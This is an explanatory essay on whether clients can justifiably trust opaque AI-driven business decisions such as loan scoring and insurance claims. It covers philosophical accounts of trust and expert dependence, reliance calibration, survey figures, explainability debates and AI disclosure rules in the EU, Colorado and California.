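# Whether clients can trust AI-driven business decisions they do not understand: disclosure, explanation and human control

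## Clients, AI decisions and what trust means

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare many of the decisions that affect their clients, who may be consumers or other companies. Banks use it to score loan applications, insurers to price policies and assess claims, and accountants and consultants to draft reports. A decision is AI-driven when an AI system makes it outright or when the system's output materially influences a person's decision, so a loan officer who mostly follows a computed score is making AI-driven decisions. Clients usually get the result, perhaps with a line or two of reasons, without seeing how the business reached it.

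What makes clients trust an AI-driven decision and what makes it deserve their trust are separate questions, and people often answer one with evidence that bears only on the other. The first is a question of psychology, which experimenters and pollsters can study by asking people or watching them. The second depends on how well the system works, how fairly it treats people and whether anyone answers for its mistakes. A business can win trust without improving its decisions, perhaps by sending a warmer letter, and clients may not notice even large improvements.

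### Three situations

A client's position depends a good deal on what the business is doing with the AI. When a bank refuses a loan because a model rates the applicant as likely to default, it is making a decision about a client whose interests partly conflict with its own. The applicant did not ask for AI and may have no other lender to go to. If the model is wrong, the bank will probably never find out, because it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

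A tax adviser who drafts an opinion with a language model, reads it over and sends it out under the firm's name is working for the client, and both want the opinion to be right. But the client hired an adviser because they lack the expertise to do the work, so they are badly placed to check it.

An airline may also *serve* its clients through an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent rebooks a stranded passenger and tells them what refund to expect. Unlike the loan applicant, who cannot question a score, the passenger can challenge the agent's answer, but is likely to act on it before any employee has looked at the exchange.

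Real cases mix human and AI work. An insurer's agent might record a claim, a model might estimate its value, and an employee might then send the client a letter that a language model drafted.

### What each party can see

The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer is the business that uses it on or for clients. A human overseer, usually one of the deployer's employees, monitors the system and can stop or change its decisions.

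In the loan case, the developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, but has probably never seen this applicant's file. The bank has the file, the score and the cut-off below which it refuses a loan, but if it bought the model from a supplier, it may know little about how the model works. The overseer sees only what is on the screen, which might be a number, a few factors that counted against the applicant and a queue of other cases. The applicant sees only the letter giving the bank's decision.

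Sometimes the deployer does not know that AI was used either. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Over half of the employees avoided revealing when they used AI for their work and presented its output as their own. Two in three had relied on AI output without evaluating it. A consultancy could therefore tell its clients in good faith, but wrongly, that their report was produced without AI. Clients often do not suspect that AI is involved. In the same survey, 47% of respondents did not know that social media platforms use it.

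Even clients who know that AI was used may be unable to see how it reached a decision. In the 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity. The most obvious is secrecy. Businesses hide their methods to protect them from competitors, to stop applicants from gaming them, or sometimes to keep critics away. The second is lack of technical knowledge. If a bank published its code, most borrowers would be unable to read it. The third is the complexity of the model itself. A machine-learning system fits its internal settings to data, and the result need not match any steps of reasoning that a person would recognise. Burrell's example was a neural network that reads handwritten digits well, but without looking for the loops or horizontal bars that a person would mention when explaining the task.

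The three obstacles call for different remedies. A legal duty to disclose can deal with secrecy, and an expert acting for the client can make up for missing technical knowledge. Neither does much about complexity, which can prevent even the developer's own engineers from understanding a system. A borrower whose bank adds up points on a simple scorecard may face only secrecy, while a company whose adviser used a large language model probably faces all three.

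### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers and engineers have defined trust differently, and the difference starts to matter when part of the decision-maker is a machine.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), started by observing that people can rely on something without trusting it. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were depending on his routine and not on his attitude to them. To trust someone, for Baier, is to depend on their good will, which means giving them a chance to do harm while being confident that they will not take it. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. People can therefore feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when their trust goes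 wrong.

Baier then refines the idea so that A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however good the intentions, by taking on more than the parents handed over. The analysis fits business clients well. A company may trust its accountant with its tax return and still feel wronged if it learns that the accountant pasted its ledger into a public chatbot, even if the return was perfect. Almost half of the employees whom Gillespie and colleagues surveyed admitted to breaking their employers' AI policies and to uploading sensitive information, such as financial or customer data, to public AI tools.

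A credit model has no good will. If Baier is right that trust depends on good will, a borrower can rely on the model, as one relies on a chair, but can trust only the bank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the idea that trust is more than reliance as widely accepted. A borrower might object that they never chose to trust the bank, since every lender within reach scores its applicants. Baier's later *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) explains that trust need not start with a voluntary act, and that the truster need not even think of the possibility of betrayal.

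Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on how people such as pilots and plant operators use automatic systems. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. Lee and See also quote the definition they consider the most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which makes trust a *willingness* to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

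For clients of businesses, trust can be defined as a willingness to depend on a decision, or on whoever makes it, while exposed to harm if the decision is wrong. Reliance is acting on the decision or letting it stand, whatever the client's attitude. This definition of trust is closer to Mayer and colleagues' than to Lee and See's, and unlike Baier's account, it allows a client to trust a system as well as a firm. But when something goes wrong, saying "the client trusted the AI" leaves it unclear who let the client down, so it helps to specify in each case whom or what the client was trusting, and with what.

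Distinguishing reliance from trust also helps avoid mistaking a shortage of complaints for confidence. A client may let a refusal stand because objecting would take months. Baier wrote that "We can still rely where we no longer trust", giving the example of shoppers who keep using the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves because they have nowhere else to buy food. The survey data also support this distinction. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between people's trust in AI systems and their use of them, so differences in trust account statistically for less than a quarter of the variation in use (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

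### Trust that a business deserves

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that increasing trust, which many businesses and governments say they want to do for AI, is the wrong aim. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had, if anything, too much trust. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", O'Neill said, so trustworthiness matters first. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture on auditing, O'Neill pointed out that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, but misplaced trust can be quite valuable to whoever is deceiving them.

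To decide whether to trust a business, a client needs some sense of its "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", according to the test quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of O'Neill's work from Britain's national research assessment. The phrase "in the relevant matters" is important because a bank may be trustworthy with deposits but careless with its credit model.

For AI-driven decisions, trustworthiness means competence, fairness and accountability. Competence is largely the same as in O'Neill's list, but here it includes reliability. Fairness is listed separately because one model may be used to assess thousands of clients, and it can be accurate on average but wrong much more often for one group. Accountability roughly takes the place of honesty, because a model is not honest or dishonest in the ordinary sense, but the business that runs it can admit an error,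 correct it and compensate those affected.

A client who has evidence on all of these still does not have proof. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge reproduces online, O'Neill argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that anyone with proof could do without it. Lee and See make a similar point from an engineering perspective, saying that trust guides reliance when a system's complexity makes it impractical to understand completely. Some writers disagree, holding that a client has to understand a decision before trust in it can be justified.

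### Calibration

Lee and See also use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on automation when they should not have. The crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capability is distrust, and they mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in capability change people's trust very little. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. For example,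 a passenger might trust an airline's agent about departure times but not about refunds.

Clients mostly need to judge individual decisions correctly, so for them calibrated trust is trust that is higher when a decision is right and lower when it is wrong. Matching the system's accuracy on average is not enough, because a client who accepts 80% of the decisions of a system that is right 80% of the time may still be choosing which ones to accept at random.

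Clients can come to trust decisions more without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones, as an invented example shows. An insurer uses a model to cut claim payments and writes to 100 affected clients. Eighty of the cuts are right and twenty are wrong. At first, clients accept 70% of the right cuts and 50% of the wrong ones. Then the insurer adds a confident paragraph about its model to every letter, and acceptance rises to 85% for the right cuts and 65% for the wrong ones.

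| | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| Right cuts that clients accept (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Right cuts that clients contest | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong cuts that clients accept (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong cuts that clients contest | 10 | 7 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 20 points | 20 points |

Total acceptance has risen from 66 to 81, and an insurer that measured trust by acceptance would report a success. Clients now accept 85% of right cuts, up from 70%, and 65% of wrong ones, up from 50%. Both rates rose by 15 points, so the gap between them is still 20 points and clients are no better at telling a right cut from a wrong one. A letter that helped them tell the difference might have produced rates of 85% and 35%, a gap of 50 points.

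The new letter did not necessarily do harm, because the number of clients who respond correctly, by accepting a right cut or contesting a wrong one, rises from 66 to 75. But it rises only because the model is right most of the time. If *p* is the share of decisions that are right, a uniform rise of 15 points in acceptance changes the share of correct responses by 0.15 × (2*p* − 1). This is a gain of 9 points when *p* is 0.8, no change when it is 0.5, and a loss of 6 points when it is 0.3. Whether it is good to raise trust across the board therefore depends on how good the decisions are, which the client cannot see.

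The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. With the new letter, 12 fewer clients write a pointless objection, but 3 more accept a wrong cut. If losing the money is more than four times as bad as writing a needless objection, which seems likely for any sizeable claim, the clients as a group are worse off. The insurer, meanwhile, receives 19 objections instead of 34.

Researchers who run experiments on trust in AI have been moving away from trust questionnaires, because a rating of how much people trust a system doesn't show whether they accept incorrect advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Seven studies reported that an intervention had a positive effect on appropriate reliance,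 five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who are a fair match for most clients of a bank or an insurer, though using them would be a weakness in research on doctors or pilots.

### How many businesses use AI, and how many people trust it

In the US, 25.0% of establishments now use AI, according to a December 2026 Goldman Sachs note cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The note draws on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions" (question reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*).

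Before November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services, so the long-run rise looks steeper than it was. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that, under the old wording, around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with that. Under the new wording, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Only the rise from that range to 25% is based on answers to the same question.

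The 28.2% figure is best read as the total share of firms that expect to be using AI by the middle of 2027. Lichtenberg writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use it within six months, which would take the total above half, but this is almost certainly a misreading. The same article puts actual use 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier, which makes the earlier prediction 22.7%, and the Census Bureau reports expectations of 20% to 23% for that period. Those predictions evidently included existing users.

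A count of firms understates how often clients encounter AI, because large firms use it more and have more clients. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. But 57% of the adopters in the study used AI in three functions or fewer. The most common are sales, marketing and strategy, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Such uses put AI close to clients, but they don't show that it makes decisions about them. The figures count an insurer as a user whether its staff edit emails with a chatbot or its model settles claims.

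Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries whether they were willing to trust AI, meaning to rely on its output or share information with it. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. In separate questions, 58% agreed that AI systems are trustworthy, with more confidence in their technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%). On these figures, at least about one person in eight considers AI trustworthy but is not willing to trust it.

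Willingness to trust AI varied widely by country, from 25% of people in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. It was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in human resources (42%), which was the survey's closest category to a business making decisions about individuals, since it had no separate category for lending or insurance. In the 17 countries with earlier data, willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. The survey answers are now two years old and come from people who had used much weaker systems.

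More recently, the polling company Ipsos asked instead about people's feelings toward AI in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in an annual series. Almost as many respondents said that AI makes them excited as said it makes them nervous, and many said both. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were more excited about products and services that use AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Someone who is excited about such products in general may still be unwilling to let one settle an insurance claim.

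## Whether a client must understand a decision to trust it

Many people hold that a client cannot justifiably trust a decision without understanding it. Their reasoning has three steps.

1. A client is justified in trusting a decision only with good reason to think it competent and fair.
2. Only an understanding of how the business reached the decision gives such a reason.
3. So clients cannot justifiably trust decisions that they do not understand.

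The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Step 1 is hard to reject, because a client who trusted without any such reason would be right only by luck. Most of the dispute is about the word "only" in step 2.

The argument is about when trust is justified, so evidence on whether people who understand a system trust it more cannot settle it. Sometimes they trust it less. Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025). Those who said they understood how large language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for the rest.

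"How the business reached the decision" can also mean several things. A client who understands the *model* knows how it turns any applicant's information into a score. One who understands the *decision* knows why this applicant got this result. One who understands the *institution* knows who set the rules, what they stand to gain, who checks the results and what happens when a result is wrong. A client can have one kind of understanding without the others. An applicant who learns that the loan was too large for their income understands the decision a little and the model hardly at all. Someone who knows that an outside inspector tests the bank's model every year may understand the institution fairly well but not the model or the decision.

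A client can understand how a model works without knowing whether it is any good. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives ten points for owning a home and five for a long spell in the same job. A client can follow every step, but only evidence about past loans can show whether homeowners repay more often. Understanding can, however, quickly expose a bad method. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had been overpaid welfare, and it assumed that they earned their income evenly across the year. Anyone with seasonal work can see that this assumption is false for them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh reports in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own case.

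### Dependence on experts

If step 2 were true in general, people could hardly ever trust someone who knew more than they did. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how a layperson can be justified in believing an expert when the layperson has not done the research, may be unable to do it, and cannot judge the expert's evidence or perhaps even follow it. Hardwig answers that the layperson can still have good reasons to believe that *the expert* has good reasons. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance their credentials or what other experts think of their work.

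Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thinks it would be paradoxical to call beliefs that rest on other people's work irrational, since people's beliefs would then become less rational the more their society knew.

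A company that buys a tax opinion is in the layperson's position. It has reason to rely on the opinion, even without understanding tax law, if it has reason to think the adviser is competent. To judge that, it needs to understand something about the profession, such as how advisers qualify and who disciplines them.

The case carries over less clearly to a credit model. Hardwig holds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A tax adviser can cite the statute and rulings behind an opinion. But when a complex model scores a loan applicant, perhaps nobody at the bank or the developer could explain why this applicant scored 580 and not 620. At best, the bank and the developer have evidence that such scores have usually been right.

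Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's further claim that laypeople who defer to experts have no evidence of their own for what they believe. The disagreement matters little to clients, who have to rely on an adviser's credentials whether or not those credentials count as evidence about tax law.

A common reply is that clients can question a human expert and have a bad one punished. Questioning gives them limited protection. Hardwig points out that a layperson who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious frauds, and that only someone with the expert's training can judge whether a layperson's objection is a good one. A client who consults a second expert still depends on an expert. Sanctions are a better ground for trust, because an adviser who could lose a licence has a motive to be careful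 whether or not the client can follow the work. Penalties cannot give a model this motive, but they can give it to the firm. They can therefore support trust in an AI-driven decision if they fall on whoever chose the model and could have tested it.

Hardwig allows one exception to deference. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments for themselves. An insurer benefits from cutting a claim, so its own assurance that the model is accurate is weak evidence. But step 2 still fails, because a regulator or an independent tester could give the client a good reason to trust the model without the client understanding it.

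### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

People often rely on medicines that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

Defenders of opaque AI in medicine add that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, they had to stop the trial early because those people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group. The defenders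 argue that when causes are this poorly understood, testing whether something works is more important than explaining how.

Lending resembles medicine in that nobody has a theory of default as complete as an engineer's theory of bridges. But a clinical trial records what happened to the patients who got the drug and to those who didn't, while a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The evidence for its model is therefore weakest for refused applicants, who have the most reason to ask for it.

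A test also supports relying on a model only for the use it tested. One neural network, trained on hospital records, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The forecast was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the same ratings to decide who could safely wait would have put asthmatics in danger. Critics of opaque models cite the case as a reason to look inside them, and defenders cite it as a reason to test a model on the exact decision it will be used for. It seems to support both conclusions. Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against explainable medical AI in 2025 and opposed opaque systems that act autonomously, but not every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

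### Reliability in place of insight

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a general theory of how someone can be justified in trusting a computation that nobody can follow. It is about scientists who run computer simulations, though Durán and Formanek think much of it extends to other uses of computers. Most computation in science is *essentially epistemically opaque* to people, meaning that they cannot, with limited time and limited minds, access and check all the steps that would justify its result.

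Durán and Formanek's solution adapts process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses an espresso machine as an illustration. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek likewise hold that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable.

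The standard theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek put part of that requirement back, because scientists do in fact worry about it. A researcher who relies on some method of checking a simulation must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. They name four sources of reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world. A bank would check that its software computes the intended score, then compare predicted defaults with actual ones.
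- *Robustness.* Researchers see whether differently built models agree. A bank could see whether a model of another design refuses the same applicants.
- *Track record.* This covers failures as well as successes.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

The bank holds all this evidence and the client holds none, so the client is back in the layperson's position and needs good reason to believe that somebody competent has checked. On the standard version of reliabilism, the client wouldn't need even that, and would be justified in trusting the model as long as it was in fact reliable. This seems too lenient a standard for someone deciding whether to contest a refusal, because whether trust is justified would depend on how good the lender is, which the client has no way to tell.

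A model's reliability is also measured over many cases, and the average may not hold for a particular client's. Suppose a model judges 95% of all applicants correctly, and a tenth of them have irregular incomes. It could be right for 97% of the applicants with regular incomes and only 77% of the others (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.95). A freelancer with an irregular income who relied on the overall figure would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy for people like them. To avoid this mistake, the freelancer needs the accuracy rate for applicants with irregular incomes, but does not need to understand how the model works. An overall accuracy rate also cannot satisfy step 1, which requires fairness as well as competence.

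### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people demand more transparency from AI than humans could ever provide. A loan officer judging whether an applicant will repay relies heavily on hunches. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that a good deal depends on the first few seconds, so that a well-dressed applicant does better than a dishevelled one. A loan officer who has to give reasons may give some that sound sensible but played no part in the decision, and may sincerely believe them.

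People accept short explanations from one another that mention only what matters. They can explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing the state of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should provide roughly this kind of explanation, and they support some form of right to it. They object to demands to see a system's inner workings. They criticise a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which said in 2018 that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be in use unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

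According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people might apply a double standard because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions, and so find only the algorithm mysterious.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that AI can be as transparent as people are, but argues that what remains hidden is different. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly, are much the same from person to person, and go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change fast, and their developers train them on different data for different goals, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has yet learned to look for. Hill would be just as wary of a new and equally varied kind of human being, and therefore denies that being warier of AI than of people is a double standard.

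This reply is stronger against some systems than others. A scorecard may well be more predictable than a newly hired loan officer if it has barely changed in ten years and the lender has studied its errors. The same can't be said of an airline's AI agent if the developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

Comparing AI with people does not settle whether clients should trust AI. If loan officers often invent their reasons, perhaps clients should trust loan officers less. Even an invented reason can be useful, though. An officer who says that the applicant's income is too low commits the bank to a claim that the applicant can check against a payslip, or against the treatment of a neighbour who earns less.

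Zerilli and colleagues also assume that transparency reduces performance, because deep neural networks tend to outperform models that people can inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that in high-stakes uses interpretable models often perform as well, at least on orderly data such as incomes and payment histories. If that is true of a lender's applicants, the lender loses its best justification for using an opaque model, which is greater accuracy. But Babic, one of the writers of an editorial in *Science* on explainable AI, told the medical magazine Proto (2021) that an interpretable program might equal or exceed an opaque one in some situations but not in all. A lender can check by building both kinds of model and comparing them on the same past loans. A tax adviser who drafts with a language model can't make that comparison, because no points system can write a tax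 opinion. "Interpretable" also tends to mean that a trained analyst can follow the model, so most clients would still need the analyst's help.

So step 2 is too strong. Test results, a track record or the word of a competent and disinterested checker can give a client good reason to trust a decision. But sometimes a client can get none of these, or only the word of a business that gains from the refusal. Understanding the decision may then be the client's only protection.

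### Why accurate decisions may still need explaining

Even clients with all the evidence of reliability they want might have a complaint if nobody told them the reasons for a decision. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan within them and hold decision-makers to account. Her example of life without it is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge, so he could not have knowingly obeyed the rules and cannot contest the basis of the verdict.

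A bank's clients have the same needs on a smaller scale. An applicant who knows what the bank looks for can spend the next year paying off the right debt. An applicant who wants to object has to know why the bank thinks a factor is relevant, and evidence alone may not be enough. Vredenburgh gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with so little information would not have known what to make of it.

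People do not have a right to all useful information. Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. She thinks a right to explanation meets these conditions where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. She includes private firms that distribute goods people need, such as credit. A company that can quickly change its tax adviser presumably has a weaker claim to an explanation.

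To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh asks institutions to describe their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and say what people usually have to do to get the result they want. They should also provide free experts, human or automated, to help people use this information. They would not have to explain the model's inner workings or tailor an account to each person. But when a high-stakes decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave them no chance to learn how to comply. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* similarly argues that unexplained life-changing decisions can stop people from shaping their lives around their own goals.

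In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from explanations. Because this may be difficult or even impossible to extract, Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh accepts that some models are too complex for a simple description to be fully accurate, but thinks that experts provided free of charge can deal with many of the hard cases. But an applicant who spends a year following a simplified rule, and is then refused again because the model works differently, would have been better off without the rule.

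*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2025) argues that explanation is only part of what is at stake. Decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about, and a business that uses an automated system sometimes fails in that duty. One side of the duty concerns evidence, including its accuracy, whether the decision-maker ignores any of it, and whether any of it is morally wrong to use. The other side is practical and includes the rule that turns the evidence into a decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant without looking at their proof that a default on their file belongs to somebody with the same name. Even if the bank explained its refusal perfectly, it would not have given the applicant due consideration.

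### A lender that is never wrong

A hypothetical lender uses a system that always predicts correctly whether an applicant would default, but gives no reasons. A baker asks for £20,000 to replace an oven, and the lender refuses.

If the baker knows the lender's record, step 2 fails for trust in the lender's competence, because the baker has the best possible reason to think the lender is right about default, even with no idea how it reached its decision. If the baker doesn't know the record, the lender's forecast still deserves trust, but the baker has no grounds for trusting it. The table applies each view to a baker who knows the record.

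| View | What the baker lacks | What somebody has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| The argument from understanding | Any justification for trusting the refusal | The model and the decision |
| Hardwig | Nothing, if a competent and disinterested person vouches for the record | The institution |
| The argument from medicine | Nothing, if the tests covered loans like this one | The institution's testing |
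| Durán and Formanek | Nothing, if there are good reasons to trust the method of checking the record | The institution's testing |
| Zerilli and colleagues | A short, practical reason of the kind a person would give | The decision |
| Hill | Assurance that the system does not discriminate in some new way | The model, though an expert could do this for the baker |
| Vredenburgh | The means to plan and to object | The institution's rules, and roughly how they apply to the baker |
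| Taylor | Nothing, if the lender's decisions have good outcomes | The outcomes, not the model |
| Grant and colleagues | Perhaps due consideration | How the institution used its evidence and chose its rule |

The refusal makes it hard for the baker to plan. It applies only to a request for £20,000 today, so the baker can't tell from it whether the lender would approve £12,000, or how a year of better takings would affect the decision. The baker could learn by applying for different sums, but only if the lender allows it and the refusals don't damage the baker's credit record.

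The baker could have a reasonable complaint even if the lender's forecast of default is perfect. The lender may have used the baker's medical records to make the forecast, or it may count one late payment as a default. Or the baker may be certain to default at 18% interest and certain to repay at 9%, so the forecast is true partly because of the rate the lender chose. Without an explanation, the baker would have no way of knowing about any of these problems.

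Real clients are worse off than the baker because they cannot know that their lender refuses only people who would default. To find out, someone would have to lend money to everyone it refused.

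## What businesses must tell clients about their use of AI

A borrower who does not know that a model scored their application has no reason to ask how accurate the model is. So disclosure, which means telling clients that a business uses AI and what part it plays, has to come before most of the other things a client might want. A business can disclose four things:

- *Interaction*: the client is dealing with a machine and not a person.
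- *Influence*: AI influences a decision about the client.
- *Role*: what part the AI plays, such as whether its score settles the matter or is one factor that an employee considers.
- *System and data*: which system the business uses, who developed it and what information about the client goes into it.

A client can learn one of these without the others. An airline might label its chat agent as AI but never mention that a separate model decides which passengers get a refund. A client who learns all four still needs an explanation to know why the decision came out as it did.

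### The EU: chatbots since August, credit scores in 2027

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, deals mainly with interactions between people and AI. It requires the developer (the "provider", in the Act's terms) to design the system so that people learn at the start of the first exchange that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four conditions for this duty: the product must be an AI system, its purpose must include a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate directly rather than through a human intermediary, and the other party must be a natural person. The duty covers professionals as well as consumers, so it also protects a company's bookkeeper who chats with a supplier's AI agent.

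Developers can omit the notice where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, as Covington described them, the use of AI might be obvious in a coding assistant for professional developers but might not be in an online helpdesk chatbot. The guidelines also cover AI agents that can deal with people while carrying out a task, according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. If an airline's agent emails a hotel to find a passenger a room, the receptionist should presumably be told that the sender is an AI.

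The guidelines took some time to become official because, under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, they would apply only after formal adoption in every language version. The Commission has since published the translations on its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Article 50 did not depend on the guidelines to take effect. National authorities can fine a business up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching it, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

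Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. They must tell people when they use a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits. An insurer whose phone system detects anger in callers' voices must tell callers that it does this, but does not have to explain why.

Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, a business that uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. The list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not pricing car insurance. A bank that scores applicants with a model must therefore tell them under Article 26(11), not Article 50, which doesn't cover systems that work only in the background.

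Article 26(11) will apply from 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it from 2 August 2026, along with most other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay was meant to give businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished. Telling loan applicants about a model hardly depends on those standards, but the duty to do so was postponed too.

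Until then, borrowers in the EU rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires businesses to tell people about solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may not have this duty if its employees make the final decision, although the EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it.

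### Colorado and California

Two American states, Colorado and California, have laws on automated decisions that start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027. Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act took effect. California issued its rules as regulations under the state's consumer privacy act. Both laws cover "automated decision-making technology", software that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores and recommendations, but they differ on how much the software must contribute to a decision for the rules to apply.

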